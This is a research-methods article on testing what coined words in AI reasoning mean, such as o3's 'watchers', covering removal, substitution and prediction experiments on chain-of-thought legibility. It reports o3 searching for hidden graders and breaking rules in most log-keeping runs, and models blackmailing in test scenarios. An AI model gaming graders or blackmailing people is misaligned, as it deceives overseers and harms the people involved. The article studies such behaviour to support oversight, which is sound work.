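A larger experiment removed strange text from the reasoning itself. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models, and all of these except the Claude models sometimes wrote passages that were very hard to read. Jose had a language model grade the legibility of each stretch of reasoning. For QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, he cut off the reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. It gave 36% more wrong answers than with its full reasoning.

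Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model. But his cut removed everything after the first illegible stretch, including any readable reasoning. A critic gave an invented sum in which "marinade" appears between the steps. Cutting at the first "marinade" would remove half the arithmetic, so the model would do worse even if the word did nothing. The critic suggested removing only the nonsensical words. Jose replied that even capable models struggle to tell which words those are, and gave a passage of near-gibberish in which the word "three" was the model's answer. He also repeated the experiment with stretches a tenth as long, in case the first version had cut too much readable text, and got similar results. The shorter stretches make the cut more precise, but it still removes everything that follows.

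Jose also sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether the more legible chains of thought were more often correct. The average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061, where 1 is a perfect correlation), with positive correlations for some questions and negative ones for others. This counts against the idea that strange language is a better way of thinking. The strange words could still contribute to the reasoning, because a model could use odd and ordinary language equally well for the same purpose.

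Removal has a more basic weakness as evidence about meaning. The model loses the text's content, but also some space to work in and the familiar look of its own reasoning, and any of these losses could cause errors. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, researchers trained a model on reasoning with words randomly dropped. Dropping 5% of the words made the model slightly worse, and dropping 20% made it much worse. The damage was about the same whether the reasoning was in its original wording or had been paraphrased first, so this damage is weak evidence about whether the original wording carried a hidden meaning.

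Replacing the word tests a more specific prediction than deleting it. If "watchers" means what the gloss says, the model should behave after the gloss as it did after the word, and "gardeners" and the rival glosses should reproduce that behaviour less well. Damaging the text can easily change a model's behaviour but is unlikely to restore it. The test should still include a deletion control, because removing a word can show that it matters in a context, but deletion cannot show whether "watchers" means graders or supervisors. Plug-in evaluation applies the same reasoning to words that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

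### The same model on a different server

Part of Jose's evidence depended on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment on DeepSeek's R1 with the same code, the same 100 questions and three samples per question, but used a different hosting company.

| | Jose's host (Targon) | Second host (Novita) |
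|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the second host's answers scored above 5 for illegibility, while Jose reported that 29.4% of his scored above 7. The accuracy gap was widest on the questions where Jose's transcripts were hardest to read. R1 got 78% of those wrong on the first host and 48% on the second. Both hosts seem to have compressed the model to the same degree, so compression probably doesn't explain the gap. nostalgebraist concluded that if either set-up was faulty, it was the first.

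Jose found this convincing, and wrote that he should have checked how well the model performed on each host before using it. He thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident. The removal experiment used QwQ, so the criticism doesn't refute it directly, though it is unclear how much of QwQ's strange text came from the model.

In a substitution test, every arm has to run on the same host with the same settings, preferably in mixed order in case the host changes something halfway through. The team should also confirm that the model scores as expected on a standard benchmark on that host. Otherwise, the team may generate 80,000 continuations to test a word that a faulty server produced.

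### The cost of unfamiliar text

Because the model didn't write the gloss, putting it in can affect the result even if the meaning is right. Paraphrase experiments give some idea of how much. Lanham and colleagues had a second model, which didn't see the question, reword the start of the first model's reasoning, and then let the first model continue. The first model's accuracy hardly changed on eight multiple-choice tests. That model was a chat assistant from 2023 that had not gone through the kind of training that gave o3 its vocabulary.

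Anthropic tried something similar with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its researchers paraphrased 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, then trained one copy of the underlying model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. The two did about equally well on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Jose cites this work for a loss of 3 to 4%, while Anthropic reports that paraphrasing did not degrade performance. Either way the loss is small, but the first copy had been trained on the new wording, whereas a model in a substitution test has had no training with the gloss. When the same researchers asked the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, its accuracy fell by 7%.

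The team has to process the unaltered text in the same way as the edited text. If it compares continuations of the edited transcripts with the continuations the model originally wrote, it may be measuring the effect of stopping and restarting. Wang and colleagues had this problem when their software reloaded saved transcripts and added hidden formatting tags to some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages.

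Text that looks neutral to a researcher may not be neutral for the model. Garcia replaced the answer line in worked solutions with a filler sentence ending "Let me verify this computation". Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. A blander sentence mostly removed the minus signs, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original format. Filling the gap in a deletion control with "something" or a row of dots could distort the model's output in a similar way. The random-word arm uses a new noun in each context so that no single word can distort the whole arm.

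Garcia recommends three checks for experiments that corrupt a model's reasoning, and they carry over with small changes:

- Run the task without any reasoning. If the model breaks the rules just as often, its reasoning may not matter to the outcome, and no gloss can be tested there.
- Note where each transcript states a decision. If one comes before "watchers", changing the word may have no effect.
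- Make similar edits at other positions, to see whether the result is particular to the coined word.

For the third check, the team can replace an ordinary word with its definition in the same transcripts, such as "deadline" with "the time by which I have to finish". Nobody doubts that this gloss is right, so any change in behaviour beyond the noise floor comes from swapping a word for a phrase. If behaviour differs by 4 percentage points (an invented figure) between "deadline" and its definition, a 4-point gap for "watchers" is no reason to reject its gloss.

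### When the model ignores or resists the edit

A gloss can also look better than it is because models may ignore unfamiliar text. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models sometimes blackmail someone, and inserted sentences that might discourage the blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other transcripts had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. Models often ignored these sentences or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point, and that the researchers picked for their meaning, had much larger effects.

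If the gloss has no effect on what the model writes next, its behaviour may match the original only because the earlier text is the same. The random arms should expose this, because "gardeners" would have no effect either. The team can also add a more natural version of the gloss by sampling many possible next phrases from the model at the point just before "watchers" and keeping those that express the gloss in English, perhaps "the graders" or "whoever scores this". Someone who can't see what follows should choose which phrases to keep. The team reports this arm separately because these phrases aren't the frozen wording.

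Models may also recognise that someone has edited their reasoning. Napa and colleagues warned four open models that their reasoning might have been edited and asked whether it had been. Most did only slightly better than guessing, even when half of the reasoning was missing. When told that one step had changed, they almost never found a paraphrased step, but they found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. Such models are therefore likely to miss a gloss that reads smoothly, but they may notice a random word like "gardeners". If they do, the random arm would differ from the unaltered text for reasons other than meaning, which strengthens the case for including rival glosses that fit the sentence.

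Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They inserted reasoning for the option the model normally rejects, such as blockbuster games over indie games. In 48.6% of cases the model moved away from the inserted view, often without identifying the text as foreign when asked. Unfamiliar style mainly made it more likely to flag the text, while a conflict with its own preference mainly made it return to its usual answer. These insertions were whole passages of argument, a far more intrusive change than replacing one word with ten. But a team testing a recent model should search the continuations for remarks such as "I didn't write that" and count them in every arm. If they are more common after the gloss than after the original word, part of the difference between those arms may be a reaction to the edit.

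## A measured case: plug-in evaluation of trained new words

A team testing a gloss for "watchers" has no answer key, so it can't tell how often its test accepts a wrong gloss or rejects a right one. Researchers can create an answer key by training a new word into a model, because they choose what the word should make the model do. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) trained seven such words, got the model's glosses for them, and measured how well each gloss worked. Their results, first released in October 2025, are the closest thing so far to a measured test of glosses for coined words.

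Three of the four researchers had argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models need new words for concepts they don't yet share. As a trial, they created one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

### Training a word and asking what it means

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and gave it a copy of an ordinary word's embedding as a starting point. They added "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, to everyday questions, and paired each question with a normal answer and one that showed the behaviour they wanted, such as a very short reply. Training adjusted only the new embedding, until the model favoured the answers with the wanted behaviour.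 Their seven words were meant to produce long answers, short answers, single sentences, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers.

Gemma never saw a definition of these words, but it could answer questions about them. The researchers asked it for synonyms. They also gave it twelve survey questions about the answers that go with the word, the tone it would use, or an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. They wrote the start of each reply, for example "responses are characterized by", and let Gemma continue. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, then condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

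In plug-in evaluation, researchers put the synonym or instruction into a prompt in place of the new word, and measure whether the model behaves as the word made it behave. This is a substitution test on a user's request instead of on the model's own reasoning. The result is the gap closed:

gap closed = (score with the gloss − baseline score) ÷ (score of the training answers − baseline score)

The baseline is the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 778 words, and the training answers for the long-answer word averaged about 1,512. With the description in the prompt, Gemma's answers averaged 1,061 words, which closed 283 words of the 734-word gap, for a score of 39%. A score of 0% means the description had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the model's behaviour further from the training answers.

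A coined word has no training answers to use as a target. The team studying "watchers" can instead use the model's behaviour after the word itself as the target and the deletion control as the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model breaks a rule in 40% of continuations without the word, 20% with it and 24% with the gloss. The gloss has then closed 16 of 20 percentage points, or 80% of the gap. This share becomes unreliable when the word has little effect. With rates of 22%, 20% and 21%, the gloss would score 50% based on a difference of one point, which could easily be noise.

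### How well the glosses worked

Hewitt and colleagues tested the words and their glosses on 100 questions not used in training. The percentages below are shares of the gap closed. "First synonym" is the one Gemma gave most often, and "best synonym" is the one that worked best.

| Intended behaviour | Trained word | Description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
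| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The descriptions did far better than the synonyms, as expected, since a paragraph can specify more than a word. Even a plausible synonym can fail. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the long-answer word, and most readers would accept it. But asking for "a detailed answer" produced answers averaging 733 words, shorter than when the researchers made no special request, so "detailed" closed −6% of the gap. "Lengthy" closed only 13%.

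The average of 83% for descriptions also hides a clear failure. The word for frequent use of "like" slightly overshot its training answers, but its description closed only 32% of the gap. A researcher who read only the average might trust that description about as much as the one for flattery, which closed 100%.

These percentages compare each gloss with the training answers, but a gloss should match the word. The raw scores that Hewitt and colleagues published make it possible to recalculate the results with the trained word's effect set at 100%. By this measure, the description of the long-answer word reproduces about 105% of the word's effect, although neither the word nor its description closed 40% of the original gap. The description of the "like" word reproduces 31%, and the description of the wrong-answer word 123%. The average across all seven words is about 91%, but overshoots cancel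 shortfalls in that figure. On average, the descriptions miss 100% by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

### "Lack" and machine-only synonyms

In the best-known result from this research, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained on terse, single-sentence answers. Gemma's reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which was nonsense, and listed "lack" as the second synonym. Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and at first thought "lack" was wrong. But when they prompted Gemma with "Give me a lack answer", its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened Gemini's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

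Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that people see as unrelated but that make a model behave similarly. "Unrivaled" is another, because asking Gemma for an unrivaled answer makes it flatter the user, although the word closes only 25% of the gap.

"Lack" is less impressive beside Gemma's other suggestions. It cut replies to 15.8 sentences, closing about 65% of the gap to the training answers, while the more sensible "statement" closed 86%. "Text" had almost the same effect as "lack", and "record" had none. So an odd noun in "Give me a … answer" can shorten Gemma's replies a lot or not at all, and a random-word arm is needed to show how much of the effect is specific to "lack".

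Gemini had never seen the trained word, so its short answers can only reflect how it reads "lack" in a strange request. It might think the request is for an answer that lacks something. Papernotes' summary of the research, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, mentions that GPT-5 may instead have taken "lack" for "laconic". If a model reads it that way, "lack" works as a synonym only because the model treats it as a misspelling.

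Counting sentences also misses part of the trained word's effect. When asked for "a lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers as one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." Hewitt found that a plain request for a single-sentence answer didn't produce this clipped tone. As a gloss, "single-sentence" would therefore score better than "lack" on a test that counts sentences but worse on a test of tone.

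A machine-only synonym is of little use to an auditor, even when it scores well. Someone who finds an unfamiliar word in a chain of thought and learns that it is equivalent to "lack" will probably misunderstand the word. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a gloss works on the model, so the team also has to check that people understand the gloss the way the model does. This is one reason to freeze a note on the gloss's scope along with its wording.

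### Where the glosses came from

Some of Gemma's synonyms probably describe the word that training started from. For the "like" word, it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which are all close to "single" and unrelated to saying "like". Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding of "single" as the starting point for at least one of their words. None of the five synonyms closed more than about 5% of the gap.

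*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) shows the same pattern. The researchers trained soft tokens, which are embeddings that work like an instruction, for a model that finds objects in images. When they asked the model directly what the tokens meant, it usually named the token that training had started from, a space. They had more success by having the model describe the objects while the soft tokens were active, then condensing those descriptions into an ordinary prompt. They ran the same procedure without the soft tokens to see what the tokens had contributed.

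Something similar may explain the limited success of the description of the "like" word. The description specifies a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone, but also the use of fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Gemma had filled its survey answers with "like" without ever giving this as the word's meaning. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added the fillers to the description because of those answers. If so, the useful part of the gloss came from another model's analysis of Gemma's behaviour, and the rest from Gemma's self-reports.

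So the average of 83% does not measure how well Gemma understands its own words. Gemini had a lot of material to choose from, and some of it was useless. When asked for an instruction that would produce the behaviour of the wrong-answer word, Gemma once proposed a philosophical chatbot called Zenith that writes 500 to 700 words at a time. Gemini discarded that proposal but kept another, which was to answer every question with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle".

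That choice gave a misleading gloss the highest score in the table. The training answers for this word came from an instruction to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer, but Gemini's description asks for single random words, strings of random characters, misspellings and refusals. The description still closed 127% of the gap, because a judge who scores only how wrong an answer is will give high marks to random characters. Someone reading the gloss would expect the word to produce gibberish, when the researchers had asked for mistakes.

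The description of the refusal word has a more obvious defect. It gives instructions for when the user's input contains the "neologism" placeholder, but ordinary questions don't contain it. The description still closed 76% of the gap, so a gloss can score well even when it is badly written and partly about the experiment itself.

Researchers can take a gloss for a coined word from any source, including another model's guess, as long as they test it. The post *Can LLMs explain their thinking modes?* reports that a model tends to backtrack and revise when it begins with "Okay" and to work step by step when it begins with "To". The post trains a new word for each opening and asks the model to describe them. The model described "To" answers as concise and precise, which is plausible, and "Okay" answers as full of humour, wordplay and puns. The post accepts both descriptions without testing them.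 A plug-in evaluation would ask the model for a humorous answer with puns and check whether it begins with "Okay" and backtracks more, and it seems unlikely that it would.

### One sentence frame, and a word the model can't write

Hewitt and colleagues used 100 new test questions, but they mostly tested the words in the same sentence they had used for training, "Give me a … answer". This resembles the problem with o3's "marinade", where one phrase supplied most of the examples. To check how much the sentence mattered, they tested five of their words in new phrasings such as "Answer in a … manner", negations, and requests that combined two words.

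| Request | Words trained in one sentence | Words trained in several sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a … answer" | 101% | 94% |
| One word, various phrasings | 75% | 96% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% |
| Two words together | 52% | 76% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% |

For the negated requests, the researchers subtracted the score from 100%, so a high figure means the model avoided the behaviour. Words trained in one sentence lost about a quarter of their effect when the phrasing varied, and about half when combined with another word in the same request. Training in several sentences, including negated ones, prevented most of this loss.

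These checks covered the trained words but not their glosses, which could easily behave differently. An English instruction to answer in one sentence, for example, probably works in almost any phrasing. If a trained word closes 101% of the gap in its usual sentence and 75% elsewhere, a gloss that closes 98% everywhere matches it in the usual sentence but is too strong in the others. A team would see the difference only by testing both in several kinds of sentence, which is the purpose of the four held-out environments in the "watchers" example.

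Trained and coined words also differ in ways that no choice of test sentence can remove. Hewitt and colleagues let Gemma read the new words but not write them, so a good score may be weak evidence about a word like "watchers" that the model writes itself.

The trained words were also simpler to use, because each described a way of answering, and a good description of a way of answering is more or less an instruction to answer that way. "Watchers" instead refers to something, and the model has to decide what to do about it. *Concept Tokens* (2026) covers words that refer to things. The researchers replaced "Eiffel Tower" with a new token throughout the tower's Wikipedia article and trained the token's embedding on the edited text. They then used prompts that asked for summaries, jokes, impersonations and analogies involving the concept. Researchers could test a noun's gloss on a similar range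 of tasks, since an error that makes no difference in a summary may spoil an analogy.

Finally, each of the seven words had a function chosen in advance and was trained on examples consistent with it. A word that emerges from reinforcement learning may have several uses or none. Plug-in evaluation has shown that a model can produce a good gloss in the easiest case, where the word has one clear function.

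### A correct gloss can miss the word

A small study on another model gives an idea of how a clearly correct gloss should score. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words into Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one, "kidmode", for answers a primary school child could follow. They tested the words on 300 questions. They also tested the English instructions that had produced the training answers. Those instructions are as close as possible to correct glosses.

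For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%, so they had nearly the same effect. For "kidmode", the word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. The instruction states exactly what the researchers wanted the word to mean, so training apparently taught the model a weaker version of that idea.

The Gemma experiment's description of the wrong-answer word had an effect 23% stronger than the word's, about the same overshoot as the correct instruction for "kidmode". The size of the overshoot alone therefore can't show that the description is wrong, but its content does, because it is an instruction to produce random characters.

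When Park and colleagues put both words in one request, the gap closed for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%, while short answers stayed fairly short. They also fine-tuned versions of the model in the ordinary way, which adjusts many more numbers than training a single embedding. The version trained for short answers sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. This made its mean answer longer than the untrained model's, giving a gap closed of −16.5%, but the gap closed was 86.9% when measured by the median. A substitution test that measures length should report the median too, since a few very long continuations could make a good gloss look useless.

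Unlike Gemma, Mistral was free to write the trained words, and it also produced new ones. Asked to describe "kidmode" answers, it wrote "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues think these may have been failed attempts at "kidmode", because the model had never been trained to write that word. If they are right, "Give me a Poornessily answer" should make the model write for children, and the same request with a random made-up word should not. This would be a plug-in evaluation of a word the model coined itself, with a gloss specific enough that the test could show it to be wrong.

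### "Evil" or "dread"

An experiment from July 2026 casts doubt on the idea that researchers know what a trained word means because they chose its training examples. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions in an evil way and in a normal way, and averaged its internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, a direction inside the model that they could add while it wrote. When they added it, another model acting as judge gave the answers an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil, so "evil" seemed a safe name for the vector.

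The researchers then trained a new word on the steered answers and asked Qwen what it meant. Its replies mostly described a masochistic, existential dread, with only a little evil. A word trained on the original evil answers came out as simply evil, so this wasn't a general problem with the method.

They checked this with a second measure, projection. They fed finished answers to the unmodified model and measured how strongly its internal activity pointed in the direction of the vector. Answers written with the "dread" word had even higher projections than the steered answers, and the judge still gave them 80.21 for evil. When the researchers dropped the word and asked the model in plain English to be dreadful but not evil, the answers matched the steered ones on projection, but their average score for evil was only 18.71.

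"Dreadful but not evil" describes the vector's effect very well as measured by projection, but very poorly as measured by the judge's score. The researchers conclude that the vector represents dread, which leads to evil when nothing restrains the model. The low score for evil is weak support by itself, since the prompt had told the model not to be evil. Projection staying high without the evil is stronger support. But the researchers had used a single detailed prompt for dread and several plainer prompts for the original evil answers. When they wrote an equally detailed prompt for "evil but not dreadful", projection was only slightly lower, and they call the difference mild evidence.

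One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the answers meant to be evil read like a drama student playing a villain, while evil people mostly talk like everyone else. If so, the model's gloss accurately described its training text, and the researchers' label was wrong.

Other traits gave less extreme results. Qwen described a word trained on "sycophantic" answers mainly as warmth, and gave "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels" as synonyms. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic again matched on projection, but their sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. Qwen described a word trained on answers full of invented facts as mysticism. The two measures agreed on this word, but perhaps only because the judge made an error. The mystical answers often corrected a false claim and then played along with it, which the judge counted as inventing facts.

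In the "watchers" example, a rival gloss could match the share of continuations that break a rule. A model that expects a supervisor in the story to check its work may run the slow test as often as one that expects a hidden grader. But the first model would probably differ in other ways, for instance by explaining itself to the supervisor or tidying the log she will read. The team can have its scorers record both whether the model breaks a rule and whom it tries to satisfy. It should commit to both measures when it freezes the gloss.

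## Predicting the model's behaviour from the gloss before looking

Forward prediction tests a gloss without changing anything the model wrote. A reader, either a person or another model, sees a held-out context up to the coined word, is given the gloss, and predicts what the model will do next. A correct gloss should make these predictions more accurate. Because the transcript stays unedited, there is no risk that the model will ignore or resist an unfamiliar phrase, as it might if the gloss replaced the word.

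The method comes from research on whether models' explanations of their own answers are useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five models another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The five then predicted that model's answer about a slightly different patient, once without its explanation and once with it. Across the 18 models the researchers studied, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Testing a gloss works the same way, with the gloss in place of the explanation.

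### Making and scoring a prediction

In the invented example, the reader sees a transcript from the log-keeping job that stops just before "watchers", with a blank in place of the word. A note below it defines the missing word as "whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task". The reader then predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model will go on to mention a penalty. Scorers who know neither the gloss nor the prediction read the rest of the transcript and record what the model did.

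The word stays blank even for readers who get the gloss, because "watchers" alone suggests supervision. A word's familiar meaning also interferes with a new definition when the reader is a model. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) told 11 open-weight models that "doctor" meant "forest" and measured how strongly they preferred "forest" to "hospital" as a related word. Each model's average preference was weaker than when a neutral word such as "class" was given the same definition. The blank should have a fixed length so that it gives no hint about the word.

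A transcript records only one of the model's possible continuations. If the model would mention a penalty in 70% of continuations of a passage, even a perfectly informed reader will be wrong 30% of the time. A team with access to the model can reduce this problem by scoring predictions against what the model does in most of its 20 continuations of the unaltered text.

### Choosing what to predict

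A good question is one that readers would answer differently if they had a rival gloss. OpenAI's study of o3 suggests some candidates. As training went on, o3 more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. It also wondered whether hidden tests would run on its code, and whether a hidden evaluation would compare two sets of survey answers and penalise any changes. The team can write similar questions for its four held-out environments:

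| Situation | Question about the model | Answer from the gloss | Answer from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding job with no sign of extra tests | Will it search for a scoring script? | Yes | No, if the word means programs that react to file changes |
| Log-keeping job after the supervisor has left for good | Will it mention a penalty for false entries? | Yes | No, if the word means people in the story |
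| Bargaining game after an offer | Will it change the offer to suit someone scoring the game? | Yes | No, if the word means people in the story |
| Web research for a user who checks nothing | Will it still expect a check? | Yes | Less likely, if the word means anyone who may read this |

The gloss is a poor basis for predicting whether the model will break a rule, because it specifies who may be checking but not whether that affects the model's behaviour. At a late stage of o3's training, 54.9% of its transcripts in a log-keeping environment contained reasoning about scoring or oversight, and 95.2% contained misbehaviour. A prediction of honest logs whenever o3 reasoned about scoring or oversight would have been wrong at least nine times in ten. The substitution test avoids this problem because it only compares how often the model breaks rules after each version of the text.

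The test should also use situations where the model might change course. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When the follow-up only changed a word such as "some" or "all", the volunteers were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. Many assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Similarly, if a model has kept honest logs for forty entries, almost anyone can predict the next one. Predicting whether the model will change an entry it has already made is more informative.

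### When the surrounding text gives the answer away

The main danger is that readers can predict the model's behaviour from the passage without the gloss. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) blanked out new Korean words in sentences and had models choose the missing word from four options. When a model couldn't define a word, it still chose correctly 85.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models saw one of these words in a sentence and had to define it, they were fully right for only 39.8% of words older than their training cutoff and 25.8% of newer ones.

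A whole transcript reveals even more. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read another model's transcript and predict whether a specific change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the other model's internal activity. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The tools' output changed some predictions, but the cases where it lacked the relevant information or misled Opus offset the cases where it helped.

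Accuracy with the gloss therefore means little without comparison groups. In the invented example, the model shows the behaviour in question in 248 of the 400 held-out contexts, and readers make one prediction per context under each condition:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: always predict the behaviour | 248 | 62% |
| Passage with the word masked, no gloss | 264 | 66% |
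| Masked passage and a wrong gloss | 256 | 64% |
| Masked passage and the gloss | 312 | 78% |

The passage by itself improves on the base rate by 4 percentage points, and the gloss adds another 12. Mayne and colleagues divide such a gain by the largest gain that was possible:

(accuracy with the gloss − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it) = (0.78 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) ≈ 35%

The gloss removes about a third of the errors that readers make without it. If the baseline were the base rate instead of the masked passage, the reduction would be 42%, but part of it would be due to information in the passage rather than the gloss.

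The team includes a wrong gloss to check whether any plausible hint would help, perhaps by making readers think harder about supervision. This gloss, "the people in the story who supervise me", is one of the rival glosses the team wrote down before the test. Readers predict the model's behaviour slightly worse with it than with no gloss, so the improvement from the real gloss depends on its content. An absurd phrase about watering roses would be a weaker comparison, because readers would probably ignore it.

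An overall base rate can also be too easy to beat. Suppose the model shows the behaviour in 90% of coding contexts, 70% of log-keeping contexts, 50% of bargaining contexts and 38% of research contexts. The average is 62%, but predicting the more common outcome in each type of context would be right 68% of the time. That is more accurate than predictions by readers of the masked passages, but 10 points less accurate than predictions from the gloss.

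A net gain can hide predictions that the gloss made worse. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) put 761 questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash that depended on the special meanings of terms at an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group. The correct definitions fixed 209 wrong answers and spoiled 6 right ones. Definitions that the model wrote itself from general knowledge fixed 86 and spoiled 79. In the "watchers" example, the gain of 48 correct predictions might consist of 70 fixed and 22 spoiled. The team should read those 22 contexts closely, especially if several readers went wrong in the same ones, because "watchers" may mean something else there.

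It is also better to give the gloss to new readers, because people who have already made predictions without it may stick to their first answers. A model reader can start each prediction in a new conversation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same predictor in both conditions, which makes the conditions easier to compare but requires care to keep them separate.

Readers' impressions of the gloss are a poor measure of its value. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

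### Predicting where the word occurs

Forward prediction can fail to show that a gloss is too broad. Someone who thinks "watchers" means "anyone who may read this, including the user" will also expect the model to worry about penalties, and will often be right. To catch this mistake, the team can reverse the test by giving readers the gloss and a set of passages, each cut off before a noun, and asking them whether the coined word comes next.

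Researchers already use this kind of test, called detection scoring, on descriptions of features inside language models. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the description as a classifier that should separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't. Two figures summarise the result: precision, the share of the reader's picks that contain the word, and recall, the share of passages containing the word that are among those picks.

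*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why both precision and recall are necessary, using an imaginary neuron that responds only to pictures of pets. In the example's small set of pictures, the description "animal" has perfect recall but only 50% precision, because it also covers animals that aren't pets. "Dog" has perfect precision but only 67% recall, because it leaves out the cat. Only "pet" scores 100% on both.

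For "watchers", the team combines its 400 held-out passages with 400 from the same environments in which the model wrote another noun, such as "the user" or "the supervisor". With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Gloss given to readers | Picks that contain the word | Picks that don't | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "anyone who may read this, including the user" | 380 | 260 | 59% | 95% |
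| "the hidden tests that grade my code" | 88 | 10 | 90% | 22% |
| "whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task" | 320 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The first gloss is too broad. Readers given it find nearly every use of "watchers", but they also pick passages where the model is only worried about annoying the user. The second is too narrow, because only 100 of the 400 passages come from the coding job. The broad gloss would score higher if the team reported only recall, and the narrow one would if it reported only precision.

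These percentages are useful only for comparing glosses on the same passages. "Watchers" is rare in the model's reasoning, so even an excellent gloss would have low precision in an ordinary sample of its text. Synonyms also lower precision, because readers can't predict from a correct gloss which synonym the model will choose. If the model wrote "graders" where "watchers" would have fitted equally well, a reader who picks that passage has understood the gloss correctly. The team should count such passages separately.

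Explanations can do badly on this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Even for the 0.6% of neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 itself rated highest, the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active with a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence of the causal role that the descriptions implied.

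Neither kind of prediction shows whether a coined word affects the model's behaviour. Even if the gloss correctly predicts where "watchers" occurs and what the model does afterwards, the word may be only a by-product of the model already thinking about graders. To find out, the team still needs to change the text and use the deletion control.

### Using a model as the reader

A full test needs thousands of predictions, so a team will probably want models to make most of them. This works only if a model can apply a definition it has just read. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *WINODICT*, using sentences in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.

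The researchers replaced the deciding words with invented ones, so that the councilmen "plested" violence and the demonstrators "sparned" it, and supplied dictionary definitions. "To plest", for example, meant to be scared of something or want to avoid it. They built 496 examples from two existing collections, Winograd and WinoGrande. A model's answer was the reading under which it found the rest of the text more probable. The figures below are for models that had first seen five solved examples:

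| Reader | Winograd, invented words | Winograd, original | WinoGrande, invented words | WinoGrande, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B (Google) | 78.6% | 95.6% | 68.5% | 85.8% |
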